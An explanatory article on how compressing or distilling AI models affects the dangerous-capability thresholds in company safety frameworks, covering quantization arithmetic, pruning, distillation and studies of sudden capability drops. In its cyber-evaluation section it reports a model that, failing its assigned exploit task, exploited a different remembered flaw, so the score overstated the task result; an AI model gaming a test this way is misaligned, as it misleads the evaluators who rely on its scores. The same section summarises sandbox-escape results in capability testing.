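# How model compression and distillation affect the capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks

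## Capability thresholds and the ways a model is made smaller

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, called safety frameworks, that set out which dangerous capabilities their models might develop, which safeguards each one calls for, and how the company will test for them. These companies, and many people outside them, shrink finished models so that they run faster, cost less or fit on smaller machines. They store the model's numbers less precisely (quantization), delete parts of it (pruning) or train a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). A developer may therefore test one model while the public uses another made from it.

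The first AI safety framework appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. The companies' thresholds mostly cover the same threats: biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

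### One threshold from end to end

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is a good case to follow, because in September 2026 a model reached it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, the worst scenario is an attacker, possibly acting alone, who uses a model to break into military or industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI derived its Critical threshold from this scenario. A model reaches the threshold if, given tools but no human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them (zero-day exploits). It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

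Developers use capability evaluations to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI used several for its GPT-6 Astra model, including ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and a grader checks for 16 steps toward a full attack. One success in five attempts earns full credit for that flaw. Astra scored 100 percent, but OpenAI did not fully trust the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

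OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, and that it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the operating system. OpenAI concluded from the combined results that Astra met the threshold.

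The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development after a Critical finding until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI instead describes delaying parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It encrypted the saved copies of the model, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It also trained Astra to refuse more reliably. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but OpenAI's September documents still apply the Critical threshold in almost the same wording as in 2025.

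### The threshold, the score and the compute count

A capability threshold describes what people could do with a model, or what the model could do alone. Nobody can test this directly without giving the model to attackers and waiting to see what happens, so developers use proxies. OpenAI sets cut-off scores in advance, which it calls "indicative thresholds", and treats reaching them as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold.

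OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. One proxy for this is a set of 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. The 36 virologists who took it averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI set the cut-off at 31 percent, rounded from the 30.8 percent scored by the expert at the 78th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78 percent. On a second test, about errors in published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.36 percent, below the cut-off of 54 percent. A third test has 60 questions about the unwritten know-how of laboratory work and a cut-off of 80 percent. Astra scored 63.33 percent as marked, but OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model may refuse a question it could answer, and this raises the score to 90 percent.

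Astra scored above the cut-off on three of its four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution, noting that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. The decision was a judgement based partly on the scores. If a compressed copy of Astra scored 30 percent on the virology questions, it would fall just under the cut-off, but it would still be unclear whether it gave a novice any less help.

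Some cut-offs have a weaker basis than the performance of human experts. For one test of protein prediction at the Critical level in biology, OpenAI set the line at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says the number was difficult to choose. Anthropic commits to even less in advance in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model reaches the policy's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons when it can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, but Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has done so.

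Critics regard this vagueness as a defect. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wanted "if-then" rules, under which a control must reach a set strength if a measurable sign of risk reaches a set value. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because words such as "severe" came with no measurable condition. The grades predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, but the criticism still applies to the thresholds quoted here. Without a measurable condition, a threshold gives no clear rule for deciding whether a smaller model has dropped below it.

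A score also depends on how hard the testers try. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance in a test, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). OpenAI tries to measure what a determined adversary could get from the model. Its testers use the strongest settings, the best supporting software they have and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they may add fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. OpenAI still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A parent model's score therefore reflects what one group of testers got from it with the methods they had at the time.

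Lawmakers use a different kind of threshold, the amount of computation used in training. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher. These figures determine which models the law covers, but they give little indication of whether a given model can help build a weapon. SB 53 therefore also requires large developers to describe their own capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for risk tiers defined by what a model can do. Compression affects the two kinds of threshold differently, because rounding a model's weights barely adds to the computation behind it but can change what the model can do.

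### Quantization

A language model consists largely of weights, often billions of numbers adjusted during training. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization reduces the number of bits by replacing each weight with the nearest of a small number of permitted values. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits.

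The simplest version needs two lines of arithmetic:

scale = largest weight / highest level

stored value = round(weight / scale)

The "largest weight" is the one with the largest absolute value in a group of weights that share a scale. When the model runs, the computer multiplies each stored value by its group's scale. For example, a weight of 0.37 might belong to a group whose largest weight is 0.70.

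| Bits | Levels | Scale | 0.37 / scale | Stored value | Weight in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −127 to 127 | 0.0055 | 67.1 | 67 | 0.369 |
| 4 | −7 to 7 | 0.10 | 3.7 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −3 to 3 | 0.233 | 1.59 | 2 | 0.467 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.70 |

Rounding to 4 bits changes the weight by 0.03, but at 2 bits the weight nearly doubles, and any weight in the group with magnitude below 0.35 becomes zero. Each bit removed roughly halves the number of levels, so the gaps between levels widen faster than the bit count falls. This may help explain cliffs, which are narrow ranges of compression where a model's measured performance drops from near its parent's level to near chance or zero.

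GPTQ and AWQ, two common methods for rounding the weights, run a sample of text through the model and use the results to limit how much rounding degrades its output. Engineers can also round the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it runs. In the usual shorthand, W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for each.

### Pruning

Pruning removes weights instead of rounding them. Its basic measure is retained density, the share of weights that remain, so a density of 0.5 means half of the weights have been removed.

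The effect of pruning depends heavily on which weights are removed. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero where they seem to contribute least. The simplest rule removes the smallest weights. Wanda, a widely used method, multiplies each weight's size by the typical strength of the signal passing through it, so a small weight on a busy connection can survive. The tables of weights keep their shape, and ordinary hardware gains little speed from scattered zeros. One compromise is the 2:4 pattern, which removes exactly two of every four consecutive weights and which some chips can use to run faster. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as neurons or entire layers, so the tables themselves become smaller or fewer.

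Density alone is a poor guide to how well a pruned model performs. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) used Wanda to prune the 8-billion-weight model LLaMA-3.1-8B in two ways, keeping half the weights each time. The original model scored 76.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. The pruned model scored 19.5 percent when Wanda could remove any weight and 4.4 percent under the 2:4 pattern.

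### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually larger, model (the teacher). A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The fuller form of distillation trains the student to match those probabilities. At each position in a text, the training program computes a loss, which the student's weights then shift to reduce:

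loss = Σ p(teacher) × log( p(teacher) / p(student) )

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. The loss, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "cold", 0.3 to "wet" and 0.1 to "dark" after "The cellar was", while the student assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.109, 0 and −0.069, for a loss of 0.040. Training slightly raises the student's probability for "cold", lowers it for "dark" and barely changes it for "wet".

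The simpler form trains the student only on text that the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "cold", the loss is −log p(student, "cold"), here 0.69, and training raises the student's probability for that word. This example doesn't show that the teacher also gave "wet" a fairly high probability, which the student can learn only from many examples. Anyone who can put questions to a model and save its answers can use this method, whereas matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's calculations. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made its "R1 Distill" models this way in January 2025 by training existing Qwen and LLaMA models on text from its own larger R1.

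### Altered copies and separately trained models

A quantized or pruned model is an altered copy of its parent. Each of its weights corresponds to a particular weight in the parent, and the basic methods don't train it on new data. Its capabilities therefore come from the parent, but how much it retains is uncertain.

A student model has its own weights, produced by its own training. Its architecture may differ from the teacher's, and it may have learned from a great deal of text that the teacher never saw. DeepSeek's students were already capable models before training on R1's outputs. Testing the teacher therefore provides evidence about only one source of what such a student learned.

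The boundary between altered copies and students blurs in practice. When training a student from scratch would cost too much, developers first prune the parent and then train the smaller model with the original as teacher, as von Rad and colleagues describe. NVIDIA's Minitron models were made this way, so their weights come partly from the parent and partly from the later training. Engineers may also retrain a quantized model to repair the damage from rounding, which again brings in new training data.

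All of this is ordinary practice in 2026. *UNICOMP* (von Rad et al.) lists 4-bit weights among the most commonly used settings, and its measurements help explain why. At 4 bits, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept more than 99 percent of the original model's score on knowledge tests with either GPTQ or AWQ, but on reasoning tests it kept 81 percent with GPTQ and 87 percent with AWQ.

Some developers now build for 4 bits from the start. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with more than 90 percent of their weights at roughly 4 bits each, so that the larger one fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI adapted Kimi K2 Thinking to 4-bit weights in the last phase of its training and published its benchmark scores at that precision. NVIDIA went further in 2025 and ran most of the original training of a 12-billion-weight model in 4-bit arithmetic. When a model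 is released at 4 bits, testing it at that precision tests the version people download. It is harder to know how often companies compress the models behind their own chat products, because they seldom publish the precision at which they run them.

In most other cases, developers test a parent model, but people run a derived model, made from the parent by quantization, pruning or distillation. Developers have reason to apply the parent's results to the derived model, since a full round of capability evaluations takes experts, time and money. OpenAI's framework ordinarily does so when the parent fell below the High threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This practice relies on the inheritance argument, which holds that the parent's evaluation and approval also cover the models derived from it. Whether the argument holds depends on how much developers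 can learn about a derived model by testing its parent.

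## What a sudden drop is and how it is measured

Many models lose almost none of their ability when compressed from 16 bits per weight to 4, then lose nearly all of it at 3. Because the loss is uneven, a developer can't estimate a derived model's ability by testing the parent and subtracting the same amount for each bit removed. The parent's test results are a fair guide to a derived model only at precisions above the sudden drop. The drop is hard to locate because its position depends on the test as well as the model.

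### What counts as a cliff

To look for a cliff, testers change one compression setting step by step and hold the rest fixed. The setting may be the number of bits, the retained density or, in distillation, the size of the student. They score each version on the same test and compare it with the parent. A model earns some points on a multiple-choice test by guessing, so the comparison should take those points out:

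retained capability = (score − chance score) / (parent's score − chance score)

A value of 1 means the compressed model matches its parent, and 0 means it does no better than guessing. *Semantic Retention and Extreme Compression in LLMs* (Laborde, Cousseau and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler ratio, the compressed model's score divided by the parent's. This ratio can overstate how much capability remains when the compressed model scores close to chance. If a parent scores 50 percent on a four-option test and its compressed copy only guesses, the copy scores about 25 percent and the ratio is 0.5, as if half the capability had survived.

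The studies below use no common threshold for how steep a fall must be to count as sudden. A strict rule would require retained capability to drop from above 0.9 to below 0.1 within one or two neighbouring settings. If each further step lowers capability by about the same amount, the decline is steady, however large the total loss. If accuracy is 40, 2, 1 and 0 percent at successive settings, the curve levels off because the score has reached its floor, and the model may still be getting worse. A developer who tests only a 4-bit and a 2-bit copy can't tell a sudden drop from a steady decline, because the 3-bit result could lie anywhere between them.

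### Cliffs in the loss

In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided the floor by measuring each model's loss on a reference solution instead of marking its answers right or wrong. They gave the model the problem and the solution, then averaged −log p over the solution's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. A rise of 1 nat divides the typical probability of a correct token by 2.7, for example from 0.80 to 0.29.

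The researchers used 64 problems for each of three capabilities: mathematics, writing short programs, and answering questions that combine facts from several documents. They tested twelve public models with 270 million to 32 billion weights, and later added two more. They used the simplest compression methods: pruning removed the smallest weights, and quantization rounded each weight to the nearest level, with one scale for each row of a weight table ("per channel"). They defined a model's pruning cliff as the highest tested density at which its mathematics loss had risen by at least 1 nat. This criterion identifies where the damage is large, but checking whether it arrived suddenly requires looking at neighbouring settings.

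| Model | Rise in mathematics loss at density 0.7 | Density where the rise reaches 1 nat | Rise at 4 bits | Rise at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 10.73 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.04 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 18.46 |
| Muse-30B | 0.17 | 0.55 | 1.58 | 11.14 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 4.70 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.68 |

At 8 and 6 bits, every model's loss stayed within 0.01 nats of its parent's. At 3 bits, the mathematics loss of twelve of the fourteen models rose by 8.8 to 26 nats. Guessing evenly among 250,000 possible tokens would give a loss of 12.4 nats, so the worst of these models did worse than random guessing. The mathematics loss of OLMo-3-32B rose by less than 1 nat at 3 bits. OLMo-3-32B also kept working with only 30 percent of its weights, whereas the performance of Gemma-3-27B, a model of similar size, had already dropped suddenly with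 70 percent of its weights left.

To separate the effects of size and training, Cheng and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models published with snapshots from throughout their training. They tested three sizes at three training stages each. Across these nine versions, loss rose steeply once density fell below 0.8. Per-channel rounding did a lot of damage at 3 bits but little at 4 bits or more. Neither limit holds for every model. At 4 bits, the smallest Gemma model lost about 2 nats in mathematics and Muse-30B lost 1.58.

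The position of the cliff depends on how many weights share a scale as well as on the number of bits. On Pythia, damage at 3 bits grew with group size, while at 4 and 5 bits it stayed near zero for every group size in the main comparison. Grouping also provides some of the missing settings between 3 and 4 bits. Each group stores one 16-bit scale, so 3-bit weights in groups of 32 take up 3.5 bits each. On Gemma 3 1B, this setting raised the question-answering loss by 0.17 nats, less than the 0.66 nats added by 4-bit weights with one scale per row.

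The pruning method matters at least as much. When Cheng and colleagues pruned Gemma 3 4B to a density of 0.3 by removing the smallest weights, its mathematics loss rose by 20.6 nats, compared with 2.1 when they used Wanda. The densities aren't exactly comparable, because Wanda leaves out some tables that the simpler method prunes, but the difference is still tenfold. Using Wanda also moved the 1-nat point from a density of 0.6 to 0.4, so a developer who describes a model's "cliff" has to name the pruning method.

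A steep curve may still be smooth. Cheng and colleagues fitted the pruning damage on Pythia with this formula:

rise in loss = A × ((1 − density) / 0.3)^γ

Here A depends on the model, and γ is 3.75 for mathematics. If the damage at density 0.7 counts as 1, the formula gives 0.02 at 0.9, 0.22 at 0.8 and 2.9 at 0.6. The curve is smooth, but pruning to a density of 0.6 removes four times as many weights as pruning to 0.9 and does about 180 times the damage. Someone who measured only those two densities would report a sudden collapse. For quantization, no smooth surface described the results well, and interpolating between measured combinations of bits and group size worked better.

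Formulas like these might let a developer predict a cliff without testing for it. The predictions were good close to settings that the researchers had already measured. The researchers used results for groups of 64, 128 and 256 weights to predict the mathematics loss of the same Pythia models with groups of 32 and 512, and the error averaged 0.065 nats. The predictions were much worse further from the measured settings. Outside the tested range of densities, every formula that used the model's size, training and starting loss missed by 0.6 to 4.5 nats. The Pythia coefficients missed by 0.4 to 1.9 nats when the researchers applied them to OLMo-2 models. The criterion for a cliff is 1 nat, so errors of this size can make a prediction wrong about whether a cliff occurs.

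Accuracy would have shown the decline in less detail, because once it is near zero it can't fall much further, however much worse the model gets. The researchers also measured the accuracy of four of the models at densities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and 17 of the 36 results were 3 percent or lower. Over the same densities, the question-answering loss of Gemma 3 1B rose from 3.4 to 10.1 nats.

For distillation, the drop has a different starting point. Cheng and colleagues used students that were already working models, so they compared each one with itself before training. They trained the students on worked answers from a commercial model, keeping the amount of training near 200,000 tokens and varying how much of the text was distinct. When the three students went over the same text about twelve times, their question-answering loss rose by 0.29, 2.55 and 4.85 nats, with the largest rise in the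 largest student. With nine times as much distinct text and the same amount of training, the loss of all three fell by about 1 nat. On two other question sets, more distinct text reduced the damage but did not produce a net improvement. Two students of the same size, from the same teacher, can thus end up with very different losses.

### When the metric makes the cliff

A model's accuracy can also collapse when its loss barely rises. The 3-bit copy of Gemma 3 1B whose loss rose by only 0.17 nats gave exactly correct answers to 2.6 percent of questions, compared with 19.5 percent for its parent. In 87 percent of cases, it kept generating text until it reached the length limit.

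A pass mark can make a gradual change look like a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden score z that changes smoothly and a test that records a pass when z exceeds a threshold τ. If z falls from just above τ to just below it, the result changes from pass to fail although the model has hardly changed. Scoring software can also produce a jump by accident. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's output, and one uncompressed model's accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.

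Researchers first debated sudden changes in ability in models that were getting bigger. These models seemed to acquire some abilities abruptly, which people called emergent abilities. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps came largely from how the abilities were scored. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change. The three researchers allowed that some real discontinuities might exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

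Later work found jumps that remained when the metric changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two exam-style tests with the probability each model gave to the correct choice, and separately with a squared-error measure. Scores on both tests still improved abruptly under either measure once the model's training loss fell below a certain point. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models learned addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that numerical rules for spotting a jump can miss obvious ones. For example, four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would fall short of one published cut-off.

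This dispute was about what happens as models get larger, so it doesn't settle what happens when they are made smaller. It does suggest a good check for a sudden drop, which is to score the same models again on a continuous measure. The 3-bit collapse passes because Cheng and colleagues found it in the loss, which is continuous. Other sudden drops may disappear on a continuous measure, particularly those on tasks with many steps.

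Suppose a model must get 50 steps in a row right to complete a task, and it gets each step right with probability p. If the steps are independent, the model completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 36% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |

If compression lowers the reliability of each step from 0.98 to 0.95, the score on a test of single steps falls by three percentage points, while success on the whole task falls from 36 to 8 percent. If each step were a single token, loss would rise by only 0.03 nats, far below the 1 nat at which Cheng and colleagues place a cliff.

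Such a drop reflects a real difference in what an attacker can do. A cyberattack that needs every stage to work fails if one stage fails, so an attacker with the weaker model is worse off. For this kind of threat, the whole-task score tracks the harm more closely than the smooth score. The smooth score is still useful because it shows how little the weaker model would have to regain. A more generous test makes the drop proportionally smaller even if the model doesn't improve. OpenAI's ExploitBench counts a task as solved if one of five attempts succeeds, and under that rule the same two models would score 90 and 33 percent if their attempts were independent. If the weaker model could notice each mistake and retry that step once, it would succeed in 88 percent of single attempts.

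### Changes that an average hides

Compression can also change a model substantially while barely changing its accuracy. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tried six quantization schemes on seven tests and counted flips, answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but as many as 13.6 percent of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which used 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, produced a negligible number of flips.

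The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right, because rounding changes a larger share of wrong answers than right ones. Rounding slightly shifts the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, which can swap its first and second choices when the gap between them is small. Models tend to have smaller gaps on questions they get wrong. On the exam-style test MMLU, LLaMA-2-70B had an average gap of 0.758 when right and 0.434 when wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 percent of its correct answers and 13.2 percent of its incorrect ones. Some of those incorrect answers became correct by chance and made up for the points the model had lost.

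Other models show the same pattern. Singh compared published question-by-question results for 1,707 pairings of a compressed model with its original, and found that the median share of flipped answers was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 pairings the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. On a 322-question test, such as the virology test in OpenAI's framework, a flip rate of 10 percent would mean that the results of about 32 questions changed, even though the overall score might stay the same.

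Some flips are unrelated to compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small models that choose among options, reran the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and question orders to measure how many answers changed. Without that baseline, a tester may attribute ordinary noise to rounding.

Beneath the answers, single tokens shift more smoothly. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, took 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models and counted how often a copy's most probable next token differed from the original's. The count closely followed a quantity called total variation:

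total variation = ½ × Σ |p(original) − p(copy)|

If the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the copy gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total variation is 0.1. The preferred token is the same here, but when the total variation averages 0.1 over many positions, the preferred token differs at roughly 10 percent of them. As long as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models is below about 0.25 nats, the number of changed tokens grows with the square root of the divergence, so four times the divergence means twice as many changed tokens. Most 4-bit models fall in that range. At 2 bits the relation no longer holds, and 94 to 100 percent of the preferred tokens differ. Felicio's count covers only changed tokens and doesn't show how many of those changes spoil an answer.

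A model's confidence can also change independently of its accuracy. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) measures confidence with conformal prediction, in which a model may return several answers to a question. Researchers use one batch of questions to set a cut-off so that the returned set contains the right answer about 90 percent of the time, then measure uncertainty by the average size of the set on a fresh batch. Removing half of LLaMA-2-7B's weights lowered its accuracy on a summarisation test from 46.8 to 28.5 percent, but the average set shrank slightly, from 3.45 answers to 3.31. In LLaMA-2-13B, 4-bit rounding with AWQ lowered average accuracy by only a point but enlarged the set from 2.60 to 2.80. A person deciding which of a model's answers to trust would therefore need both measurements.

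### Which abilities fall first

In the same study, tasks failed at different levels of pruning. The researchers pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B with Wanda in steps of 10 percent and recorded its accuracy on five tasks.

| Retained density | Exam questions | Reading comprehension | Commonsense inference | Choosing a dialogue reply | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 63.4% | 87.0% | 56.9% | 63.4% | 60.2% |
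| 0.7 | 62.0% | 83.9% | 59.1% | 57.4% | 53.9% |
| 0.6 | 56.9% | 81.1% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 51.3% |
| 0.5 | 48.7% | 61.8% | 28.0% | 37.3% | 48.0% |

Commonsense inference scores rose slightly as density fell to 0.7, then lost more than half their value by 0.5. Summarisation declined gradually from early on. Reading comprehension held up until 0.6, then lost 19 points in one step. Whether the drop in commonsense inference meets the strict rule for a cliff depends on the score expected from random guessing. Every question had six options, so guessing among all of them would score 17 percent, which puts retained capability at 0.28. But two options were "I don't know" and "None of the above". A model that ignored them would score 25 percent by guessing, which puts retained capability at 0.09.

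Capabilities do not degrade in a fixed order that a developer could rely on. Cheng and colleagues found that before the cliff, question answering was the least damaged of their three capabilities at nearly every density tested in the Qwen3 models. In Qwen3-4B, its loss fell by 0.79 nats at a density of 0.7. In the Gemma models, it was the most damaged at the mildest levels of pruning. A lower loss also does not necessarily mean better answers. Four pruned versions of OLMo-3-32B had a lower question-answering loss than the original but got no more questions exactly right.

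Compression seems to do more damage to tasks that take several steps. Von Rad and colleagues' figures for 4-bit LLaMA-3.1-8B, quoted earlier, showed much larger losses in reasoning than in knowledge. Dutta and colleagues saw 12 to 30 percent of answers flip on GSM8K, which requires reasoning to a numerical answer, and only 2 to 4 percent on trivia questions. Cheng and colleagues, summarising earlier studies that include *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), reported the largest losses in knowledge-intensive tasks and harder reasoning problems. Larger losses in reasoning would be expected if errors compound over many steps, though the longer tasks were often harder as well. Difficulty alone does not reliably predict how many results compression will change. In Singh's records, it changed the result on a median of 4.8 percent of items in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science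 questions, and on 14 percent in the easier MMLU.

These measurements mostly don't cover long contexts or agent tasks. Cheng and colleagues cut their texts off at 1,024 tokens, and the uncertainty study allowed 2,048, but an agent working through a codebase may read many times that. Compression could harm performance more on agent tasks because they contain many dependent steps, or less because the model can see an error message and try again.

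These compression studies show roughly where sudden drops occur in school mathematics, short programs and general question answering, but none tested a dangerous capability such as virology troubleshooting or exploit development. If errors compound across the steps of an exploit as they do in other multi-step tasks, a compressed model should lose the ability to complete an exploit before it loses the ability to answer single questions about laboratory work. A developer who tested only the questions would then overestimate the remaining exploit skill. This is still a prediction, and letting the model retry could reverse it.

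## Why quantization and pruning make accuracy collapse

The simplest reason quantization makes accuracy collapse is that the weights in a group share one scale. A single large weight widens the gaps between quantization levels for the whole group, and at low precision the smaller weights round to zero. The collapse can also come from how errors spread through the network and how the original model was trained, but pruning needs a separate explanation.

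### Outliers and the shared scale

In the earlier example, a weight of 0.37 belonged to a group whose largest weight was 0.70, and 4-bit rounding turned it into 0.40. Suppose the group also contains an outlier of 7.0. The highest 4-bit level is 7, so the scale becomes 7.0 / 7 = 1.0, and 0.37 / 1.0 rounds to 0. Every other weight in the group with magnitude below 0.5 also becomes zero. At 8 bits the same outlier does little harm, because the scale is only 0.055 and 0.37 becomes 0.386.

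Using smaller groups of weights, each with its own scale, limits how many weights an outlier affects. If a row of 4,096 weights has a single scale, an outlier affects the other 4,095. If engineers split the row into groups of 128, a typical size, it affects the other 127 in its group. The extra scales add only 0.125 bits per weight.

Engineers can also clip the outlier to 0.70, which returns the scale to 0.10 and the smaller weight to 0.40 but leaves the outlier wrong by 6.3. They can instead store the outlier separately at 16 bits, which avoids both errors but takes extra memory. Methods such as SpinQuant multiply the weight tables by rotation matrices, which spread a large value over many positions. Each of these choices can lower the bit width at which accuracy collapses, so two 3-bit copies of the same parent model may differ greatly in accuracy.

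### Weights that a model can't lose

Clipping an outlier is safe only if its exact size doesn't matter much, and for a few weights it matters a lot. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single weight, which they call a super weight, can raise a model's perplexity a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss in nats, so a thousandfold rise adds 6.9 nats to the loss.

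LLaMA-7B has just one super weight, a weight whose removal makes accuracy collapse, according to Apple, whose researchers took part in the study by Yu and colleagues. Removing thousands of the model's other outlier weights, including larger ones, does only slight damage. The super weight sits in an early layer and produces a huge activation that persists through the later layers, whatever the prompt. This activation holds down the probability of common words such as "the". Without it, those words become too likely and meaningful words become less likely. When Yu and colleagues preserved the super weight and clipped the other outliers, simple rounding worked with much larger groups of weights than before.

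*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that removing the listed super weights from five models greatly increased perplexity in all five. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951 and cut accuracy on a four-option science test from 60.6 to 27.0 percent. Perplexity rose by a similar amount in OLMo-7B, but accuracy fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent.

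Subramanian and colleagues then removed the largest weights from five other models, including LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but this test can't establish that, because they chose the weights by size alone. Yu and colleagues had located super weights by looking for spikes in the activations, and the five models may have super weights that aren't their largest weights.

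Models seem to differ in how much they depend on a single component. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA-8B fell into repetitive loops after losing one activation channel, while LLaMA-3.1-8B lost only a little accuracy without its strongest channel. LLaDA-8B fills in text over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

Super weights probably explain few of the sudden drops in accuracy seen in pruning. The simplest pruning method removes the smallest weights first, so a super weight would be among the last removed.

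### Weakened signals and broken computation

Rounding errors in the weights don't by themselves show whether a network has stopped working or only become less precise, so Zhou, Cao and colleagues looked inside compressed models in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026). They quantized LLaMA-3.1-8B using GPTQ with groups of 128 weights, then had it complete simple facts, such as "The capital of France is". The 16-bit original completed 7,777 facts correctly. The 4-bit copy got 5,661 of these right, while the 2-bit copy failed almost completely.

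The researchers concluded that the two copies fail in different ways. In signal degradation, the network does much the same computation as before, but less precisely. In computation collapse, its components stop working and the answer is lost in the first few layers.

Zhou and colleagues first checked where the right answer ranked among the model's possible next tokens. In the 4-bit copy it usually stayed near the top, often in the first five, but in the 2-bit copy it fell to a rank in the thousands. They then used the logit lens, which converts the state after each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The right answer never emerged in the 2-bit copy, but it emerged in the middle and later layers of the 4-bit copy even on questions that copy got wrong, though with too little probability to become the top-ranked token.

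Another test, activation patching, copied internal states from the original model into the compressed ones. Replacing the state at the last token of the subject ("France" in the example) in an early layer made the 4-bit copy much more likely to answer correctly. The same replacement didn't help the 2-bit copy, which suggests that its later layers couldn't use even a correct signal.

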